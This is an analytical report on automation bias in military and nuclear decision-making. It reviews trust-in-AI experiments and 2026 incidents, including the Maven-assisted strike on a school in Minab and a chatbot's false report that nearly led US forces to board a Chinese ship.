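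People followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the adviser was well tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing. Some apparent overtrust in machines may therefore be a readiness to take advice from anyone who seems qualified.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

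| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. About half the advice was wrong, so the rates among wrong-advice trials are about twice as high. The predictions of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap, although the cadets' figure comes from only 20 mistakes.

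The 3.9% and 8.3% figures are shares of all trials, so they also depend on how often the researchers chose to make the AI wrong. An aid that erred once in a hundred cases would mislead people far less often overall, even if they were just as bad at noticing its errors. Neither figure is therefore an estimate of how often an officer would be misled in service.

The 44% figure for rejecting right advice may overstate algorithm aversion, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected right advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, which would produce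 about 524 trials with AI advice before any exclusions. The analysis has 516. This casts doubt on their conclusion that people in both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

The 229 "rejections" are a second sign of this. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, that count would mean they turned down good advice 89% of the time. That rate is hard to believe as a measure of distrust, especially since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and would often have needed no correction. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment is better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

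### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's courses on AI, helped the cadets resist bad advice, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in many other ways. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but three years of using chatbots could still change how people treat advice from an AI. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets.

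Skill may matter more than any of these. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, and people who can do a task have good reason to overrule an adviser who gets it wrong. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets were probably harder to mislead, but it is unclear whether their training was the reason.

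The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that they paid attention to the right thing. The young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. They were also more sceptical of AI in general than the civilians were. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly agreed.

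The cadets' attention to testing was sensible, but it could also be exploited. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets' extra trust was based only on the label. In service, an officer usually has to rely on someone else's account of how a system performed in tests.

The design also could not test errors of omission, one of the two kinds of error in automation bias, because every participant saw the aircraft and gave an answer before hearing any advice.

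### A false warning from an AI that had always been right

An undergraduate thesis experiment, described in Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, put people in a position closer to Stanislav Petrov's, with a machine warning of attack while the other evidence looked calm. The 113 participants each read five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds for each crisis. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators that participants could read for themselves. They estimated the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons and decided whether to strike first.

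Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had written them to suit the experiment. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how well they and the AI were doing. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

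| Group | Earlier experience of the AI | Launched in the final crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI | No failures in four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed | One absurdly high warning in a low-risk crisis | 9.1% |
| No AI | None | 8.8% |

The groups were small. The percentages and the total of 113 fit only one split, in which 11 of 35 people launched with the reliable AI, 4 of 44 with the AI that had failed and 3 of 34 with no AI. The threefold increase is therefore a difference of eight people between the reliable AI group and the group without AI. Tao reports that the difference is statistically significant, but its true size could be much smaller or larger.

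Tao acknowledges that no group received advice from a human. A trusted analyst who said there was a 67% chance of attack might have persuaded just as many people. If so, the experiment measured deference to any adviser with a good track record, human or machine. This is a serious possibility because human advice influenced people about as much as AI advice did in the aircraft experiments.

The AI in Tao's experiment based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could see, so it had no secret information to support its warning. Participants might still have thought that it could interpret those indicators better than an amateur, and 68% of them reported no significant relevant expertise. It is harder to excuse starting a nuclear war within 105 seconds in response to a 67% risk estimate that the visible evidence did not support.

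Tao gives reasons why the effect might be weaker or stronger in a real crisis. Leaders might take more care when millions of lives depended on the answer, and might be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far more stress, could face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and might have years of good experience with the system instead of four successful predictions. The experiment does not show whether the effect would be weaker or stronger overall.

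### Why reliable aids receive less scrutiny

Research on other kinds of automation had already found that people check a dependable aid less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking takes effort and seems like a waste of time after many checks have found nothing wrong.

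This is sometimes called a paradox, but a better aid can be safer even when its users catch a smaller share of its errors. In an invented example, an aid makes an error in 1 case out of 10 and its users catch 80% of the errors. In 10,000 cases it makes 1,000 errors and 200 get through. A better aid makes an error in 1 case out of 1,000, and its users, who have grown complacent, catch only 20%. In the same number of cases it makes 10 errors and 8 get through, one twenty-fifth as many as with the first aid.

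Designers will underestimate the risk if they assume that users catch the same share of errors with a new aid as with the old one. In this example, a designer who applied the 80% catch rate measured with the old aid would expect only 2 errors in 10,000 cases to get through with the new one, but the true figure is four times higher. Keeping a human in the loop adds less protection as the machine improves, so a safety estimate needs a catch rate measured with the aid that people will actually use.

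Averages also matter less in military warning than in routine work. Eight uncaught errors may be acceptable if each leads to a wasted patrol, but one could be intolerable if it is a false report of a nuclear attack.

### Training people by letting the machine fail

Tao's second result suggests a remedy. People who had seen one AI failure launched about as often as people who had no AI, and the AI's warning no longer significantly raised their estimates of the risk. Tao recommends exercises in which operators meet several kinds of failure. Such exercises would address a weakness in the training of Patriot crews, whose drills never included a computer error.

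The evidence is promising but narrow. Participants saw the AI exaggerate a warning in training, and its error in the final test was also an exaggerated warning. They may have learned only that this AI overstates danger, which is quite different from missing an attack or leaving the one important report out of a summary. They had also seen the failure at most a few scenarios earlier in the same session, and nobody knows whether the lesson would last through months of routine work in which the system was right.

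An operator who has learned to doubt warnings may also dismiss a real one. The final crisis could not test for this because its only warning was false. A useful trial would include correct warnings after the AI's failure, to see whether people still acted on them. Without such a trial, a fall in launches could reflect better judgement or just less trust.

Realistic failures also need equipment with no connection to the live warning system, as the false alert of November 1979 showed.

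### Time pressure and workload

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, argues that heavy workload, short deadlines and high stakes significantly amplify automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covering aviation, medicine and military work. The review attributed automation bias to limited attention and found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about.

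The effect of time limits has been measured much less often in military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn regarded it as well established and did not set out to test it, but their harder rounds give some indication. When participants had less time and one identifying feature was completely hidden, they changed their answers after AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often, a modest rise from a little over 20%.

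That figure cannot be attributed to time pressure alone, because the missing feature would also have made people less sure of themselves. The rise was 4.1 points when the adviser was human. Difficulty made people rely more on advice in general, with no sign that the effect was larger for machine advice.

The experiment is also a poor guide to the effect of deadlines in a nuclear crisis. A person who has seven seconds instead of ten to look at a picture loses a little certainty, but one who has five minutes instead of an hour to read reports may have to skip the originals and depend on whoever or whatever condensed them. It is reasonable to expect more reliance in the second case, but these experiments do not show how much more.

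For a virtual-reality study, Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, in which the participant is sworn in as president and then told of an incoming nuclear strike. The participant has only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before American land-based missiles are destroyed. Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton SGS, the university's science and security programme.

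Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, which draws on an interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of the participants chose to launch, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be a false alarm. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a newspaper report published during the study, quotes Kütt as saying that most people picked an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond. Weiner told Riles that people under this pressure fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets before human lives.

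In a seminar abstract published by Princeton SGS, the researchers conclude that their results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming attack. The launch rate alone does not establish that, because a participant might have believed the warning and thought, as deterrence theory requires, that the United States must answer an attack. Participants' reasons are better evidence of rationality than their choices, and Weiner and Kütt have deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

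The launch rate also does not show how the deadline affected people's decisions, which would require a comparison with people who faced the same warning but had more time. The finding most relevant to machine advice is that most people launched despite a caution about false alarms, so a caveat can reach a decision-maker intact and still have little effect.

### What senior officers say they trust

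Cadets, students and members of the public may behave differently from experienced officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the armed forces will choose future generals and admirals from this group.

Lushenko asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally powerful enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which varied at random in nine features, such as purpose, precision, degree of human control and effect on casualties. Because the features varied at random, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed trust on average. The ratings ran from strong distrust to strong trust, and he converted them to a scale from 0 to 1.

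Officers' average trust in AI rose with the system's precision, from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for carrying out strikes. International regulation and some human control also increased trust.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier commentary, described service members as questioning the merits of working with AI in a similar hypothetical war. The survey scores are slightly more favorable, since even the least precise system scored above the neutral point of 0.5. Both findings can hold if officers accept particular uses of AI while doubting the general idea of working with it.

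Lushenko presents the survey as the first experimental evidence on military trust in AI during crisis escalation. This overstates what the survey tests, because the war in the scenario has already begun and the officers make no decisions. They say how much they would trust a system without receiving its advice, and people's stated trust may not reliably predict what they do when an alarm sounds and they receive a recommendation.

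Officers' preference for using AI in intelligence work rather than strikes may still carry risks. Commanders use intelligence to choose targets and judge threats, and an error in it may reach them looking like an established fact. Officers may feel that an AI that only collects information can do less harm than one that helps to attack. If they check it less for that reason, they may miss the mistakes that are hardest to see later.

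### Advice that agrees with its readers

In most of these experiments one person answered alone, but in a crisis people usually decide in groups. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, ran a workshop in which groups worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report that participants embraced AI output when it supported their views ("It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said) and tended to set it aside when it did not.

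The participants included analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group went through the same crisis three times. The first round had ordinary intelligence and diplomacy, the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third added warnings about where bias might enter the discussion. Few groups said they had stopped to ask what assumptions lay behind the AI's output or how they would detect an error in it. Participants also noticed that graphs and precise probabilities made the output look more credible.

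This evidence is suggestive at best. The report omits the number of participants and how often groups accepted or rejected the AI, and it relies on what people said afterwards, including what they imagined real leaders would do. Because every group met the same scenario in the same order, any improvement in the third round could have come from practice. But the pattern is familiar in human judgement, and it would matter even if the AI were unbiased.

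Suppose a group thinks there is a 60% chance that an enemy is preparing to attack, and consults an AI that is right 80% of the time, whether or not an attack is being prepared. If the AI agrees, the group should raise its estimate to about 86%; if it disagrees, the group should lower its estimate to about 27%. Over many such consultations, the average estimate stays at 60%. But if the group accepts the AI's advice only when it agrees, its estimate either rises to 86% or stays at 60%, and the average becomes about 74%. Consulting the AI then makes the group more convinced of an attack, on average, even though the AI is not biased toward either answer.

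Selective trust also explains how the same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The aircraft experiments measure these as separate tendencies across many people. In a real discussion, the same officer might accept a weak assessment because it fits the plan and later reject a sound one because it does not. Training people only to trust AI more, or only to trust it less, would not fix that.

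### Advice and summaries from language models

None of these experiments gave serving officers advice or a summary from a language model during a simulated crisis. Lushenko's officers received no advice, and the cadets saw one-word recommendations about aircraft. Tao's experiment came closest, because its participants believed that a language model had written their risk assessments. But most of them lacked relevant expertise, and they read a probability and a recommendation rather than a summary of documents.

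In the aircraft task people could look at the wings, and in Tao's crises they could read all 25 indicators, so anyone who doubted the AI's recommendation could check it against the evidence. But a summary often replaces the evidence, so a reader may miss whatever it leaves out. The cadet experiment could not measure this kind of error, an error of omission.

Language models may also be more persuasive than a label on a screen. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. It also found that the most effective designs get users to verify the output themselves. Explaining its reasoning may therefore not make an AI safe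 to rely on, because a reader with little time may treat the explanation as a substitute for checking.

Researchers could test this directly by giving serving officers a file of intelligence reports and a summary that omits one important qualification. They could vary the time allowed and whether officers were told that a human or a language model wrote the summary. Recording how often the officers opened the original reports would show whether they had checked the summary and so had a chance to notice the omission. Some officers should receive a faithful summary, so that the experiment could also measure how often they wasted time doubting a good one.

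## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab in 2026

The US military used Anthropic's language model Claude in its war with Iran before researchers had tested how officers rely on such models under time pressure. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that American forces used to choose targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US intelligence records still described the building as part of a naval base, though it had been a school for years. How far Maven contributed to the mistake is in dispute, and the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October 2026.

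### From raw data to a strike package

Maven began in 2017 as software for finding possible militant hideouts in drone footage. Palantir, a data analytics company, has since turned it into a platform for planning strikes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it works, partly from a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer:

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems.
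2. It lists possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
3. For each target, it finds the unit best placed to strike and proposes a weapon and a line of attack.
4. A commander reviews this package and can order the strike by clicking on a screen.
5. After the strike, the software reads the damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes.

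Claude was added to the system in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that it ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Both accounts can be right if creating a target means entering a new site in a database and ranking means sorting the sites already there.

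That distinction matters less than it seems for Minab, because the site was already in the database under a false description. A language model that drafted a legal justification from that description could have produced a well-argued case for attacking a school. It is unknown whether Claude processed the Minab entry. By May 2026 the government had barred Anthropic from military work and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it, because Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

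### How much faster did targeting become?

With Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly did targeting work that had once taken some 2,000. These figures don't measure whether 20 people check each target as well as 2,000 did.

The official counts from Iran give a sense of the pace. The first row of the table comes from Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), the second from a sworn declaration by Stanley quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, and the third from a White House count in Klare's article.

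| Period | Targets struck | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | About 3 minutes |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | About 4 minutes |

Nobody had to review a target in 86 seconds, because staff work in parallel and had prepared much of the list before the war. Maven also does not account for all of the pace. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), described the opening as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, so American forces managed about half as much without Maven in 2003. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets, but that figure is probably the number struck, not the number the software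 proposed.

The saving in staff may matter more than the saving in time. Suppose that a careful check of one target's file takes two hours of staff time, and that software does all the other work. To check 1,000 targets, a staff of 2,000 would need to work one hour each, while a staff of 20 would need 100 hours each, or more than a week of 12-hour shifts. Unless the military keeps extra people for checking, checking becomes the slowest step and the obvious one to skip.

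### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the same compound. The timeline below draws on satellite analyses in Military Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), on The Decoder, and on IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*.

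| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building inside the military compound |
| By 2016 | A barrier separates it from the base, and it has its own entrance |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
| December 2025 | Surveillance shows dozens of people in the courtyard |
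| Weeks before the war | Analysts rush to update records on thousands of sites and do not finish |
| 28 February 2026 | The building is on the list of targets for the first day |

The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder, summarising an investigation in the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so the analyst's note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. If they only reread the existing record, those reviews added no independent evidence. A recent photograph or the school's own website would have added some.

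Senior officers also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets. Analysts had first updated intelligence on mobile missile sites and aircraft because these threatened American forces most. Fixed sites such as the Minab compound were a lower priority, and some of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than a decade old.

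A further check, target vetting, might have caught the error. Analysts test the intelligence behind a target before a commander approves it. American doctrine makes this step optional, although the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out after the strike. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anybody ordered vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

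CENTCOM also had few people whose main job was to look for schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut more than 90% of the military's staff for preventing civilian harm, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one.

These details come mostly from anonymous officials, and there are fewer independent accounts than articles. IBTimes UK and Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, retell the same CNN story, which had three sources. According to The Decoder, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases, was replying to questions from Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times article may have been Bloomberg's work. The basic point about old intelligence is better supported, because Reuters (2026) and The New York Times each reported it in March, citing officials they had spoken to themselves. The claim that commanders overrode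 explicit warnings depends much more on CNN.

### What is known about the missile and the dead

The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school. Fragments found at the site also came from a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only warring country known to have Tomahawks, according to ProPublica. Within a week, the military's first assessments pointed to an American strike. President Donald Trump nevertheless said in the summer, "I don't think it was us" (Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026), before accepting in July that a mistake or old intelligence was possible. Officials told Bloomberg that two missiles hit the school, though the Associated Press still listed the number as unknown in July.

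The number of deaths is less certain.

| Deaths | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|
| 150 students | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva |
| 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers | Minab's prosecutor |
| 157, including 123 children | Independent investigators |
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, as CNN reported them |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities, speaking to The New York Times |

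Some of the confusion comes from the figure of 168, which CNN gives as the number of children killed, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives it as state media's total for everyone killed. The two middle figures, both reported in Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), are probably the best because they are close to each other and break the total down. But the prosecutor's categories, as Shalev lists them, add up to 155, one short of the total.

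### Did AI contribute?

According to the published accounts, the false statement about the school came from a database that people maintained. Minab differs in this respect from the 2026 case in which a chatbot's report nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship. There is also no good evidence that software misread an image. Military Times cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%. That is poor, but a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

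It is less clear whether Maven proposed the building. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site. Klare writes that the site was added to an AI-generated list without enough human supervision, but in the same paragraph calls AI's role unclear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) describes a site that had stayed on target lists for years. If that is right, Maven may have relayed or ranked an old target rather than found a new one, and planners could have struck the school without Maven.

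A more serious possibility is that people expected Maven to catch the error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, cites officials who said some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on the system and assumed it would flag old or inconsistent intelligence. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the system doesn't flag it. Maven could have contributed to the strike this way even if it produced no false statements.

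Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. This is a reasonable defence of the product, but it makes the officials' complaint more worrying, because if Maven was never meant to find stale intelligence, some of its users were relying on a safeguard that did not exist.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which the databases contained warnings that the intelligence was old and commanders went ahead anyway. The two accounts could describe different people, since a planner using Maven might not have seen a warning that a senior officer had already set aside. But officials also have an interest in blaming software for a decision that people made, and Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. The full investigation may resolve the conflict if it includes a record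 of what appeared on each screen.

The UN mission gives a different reason for the strike. It found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. American officials have described the target to reporters as a naval base, without mentioning a commander. A tip about one person's whereabouts would have involved different intelligence and much more urgency, so this disagreement affects how much weight to give the old database entry.

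### Human approval and the loss of time

Defenders of Maven point out that people made the decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports or controls the process of choosing and striking targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* finds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI chose the school on its own. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because they had fed old data into Maven.

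The history of the databases supports this defence. In the mid-2010s, American target data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 Congress's auditors identified long-standing deficiencies in MIDB. Joseph Votel, a former head of CENTCOM, says his staff used to leave a lot of intelligence unread because it had too few analysts. Software that can process all of it might have found the 2019 note if someone had connected the two systems.

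Critics answer that an approval means little if the person giving it has no time to check the target. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

Lack of time cannot explain the whole failure. The analyst's note went unused for more than six years, most of them without a war to plan, and the pace of targeting in 2026 could not have changed that. The demand for speed also came from political leaders and commanders, who could have made it whatever software they used. The critics have a stronger argument about the last few weeks, when staff still had warnings and could have acted on them through vetting. The school was on the target list because of old data, and haste is the most likely reason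 that nobody removed it.

### Investigations and new tools

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a first version in April, which CENTCOM then kept. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from the work of tracing failures that went back years. Kaine asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August how analysts can report doubts about a target and why the 2019 concerns had no effect.

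The UN mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had acted recklessly, knowing of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The finding is not binding. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

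Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule the target out, according to a source in Bloomberg's investigation. Some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. The Pentagon has announced a new programme of AI agents. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, a less established source, reports that the Pentagon has also told every branch of the armed forces to adopt Maven by September 2026.

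The new tools could help if their warnings are specific. In an invented example, 5 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and the database marks 600 records as old, including those 5. Fewer than 1% of the warnings then point to a real mistake, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to ignore them all. A comparison with public maps might instead flag 20 targets, of which 4 (20%) are civilian, and a small team could examine all 20 in a day. A warning that a map shows a civilian site would be much harder to dismiss than a warning that the record is old.

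Even a good warning does not help if commanders can override it without giving a reason, as they reportedly did in February. Keeping a flagged target off the list until a named person clears it would address that more directly than better software, but it would also slow the campaign. If staff did expect Maven to find stale intelligence, a tool that actually looks for it may lead them to check even less, so its designers need to know how many errors it misses.

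### More checking or more targets?

The evidence suggests that on the first day of the war, any time Maven saved was used mostly to strike more targets. The assault was about twice the size of the 2003 assault, analysts had not finished updating the records, and CENTCOM had one person left to work on civilian harm. The pace then fell from 1,000 targets on the first day to an average of about 320 a day after the first four days. The slower pace could have left more time to check each target, but the strike counts do not show whether anyone used it that way.

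According to Developments Today, officials believe that targeting in the campaign, Minab included, was still better than it would have been without Maven. Maven may have reduced the share of targets that were wrong. But if it halved that share while letting commanders strike twice as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes would not change.

In a missile warning, the incoming missile's flight time sets the deadline, but the Americans set their own deadline for the strike at Minab. Analysts left fixed sites until last because these posed little immediate threat, which was also a good reason to strike them last. A naval compound would still have been there a week later. Commanders may have wanted to hit everything at once, before the Iranians could move people and equipment, and a report that a senior officer was inside would have made the strike even more urgent. But if the building was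 on the list only as part of an old base, waiting a week to look at a new photograph would have done very little harm.

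## The chatbot report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the same war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from a chatbot, not from an old database as at Minab. An analyst had asked the chatbot about the ship's cargo, received a wrong answer, and then used AI again to turn that answer into a standard intelligence report. Officials found the error shortly before the boarding, when military aircraft were already in the air.

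Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on anonymous sources, and some claims have more sources than others. The table draws on the CNN passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), and on two summaries, Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

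| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One |
| Younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny | Several |

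Many other outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their reports don't independently confirm it. Some also added details, and plausible ones can enter a story whenever somebody rewrites it, with or without AI. Novak (2026), in *'Almost Started a War'*, says the components were going to Iran's nuclear programme, although the news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake, while most accounts mention only "officials".

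### What happened and what is unknown

The analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that this intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The analyst probably worked there too, though CNN says only "a special operations command analyst". The chatbot combined open-source intelligence, which is publicly available, with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It then misidentified the cargo.

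CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The use of secret material suggests a system on a classified network, because a public chatbot could have used that material only if the analyst had typed it in, which would have been a serious security breach. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the distinction may not matter much for accuracy.

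Nobody has explained publicly what made officials look at the report again and find the error, or whether the boarding was minutes or hours away. This is the largest gap in the public account. If a routine review before every boarding caught the error, the military had a working safeguard, though a very late one. But the next false report might get through if this one was caught only because an officer happened to feel uneasy.

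The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) reports that American special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 and seized goods on their way from China to Iran. That raid did not lead to a war, but boarding a Chinese ship during a war, on a false charge of nuclear smuggling, would probably have been more provocative. A diplomatic crisis seems the most likely result, with a smaller but real chance of an armed clash.

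### Responses from Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* cites an official who said the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific had replied to CNN.

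Within days, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, demanded an investigation. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the records of this case and of Minab. The senators receive classified briefings and may know more than they wrote, but their letter cites only "public reports", so it does not corroborate CNN's account.

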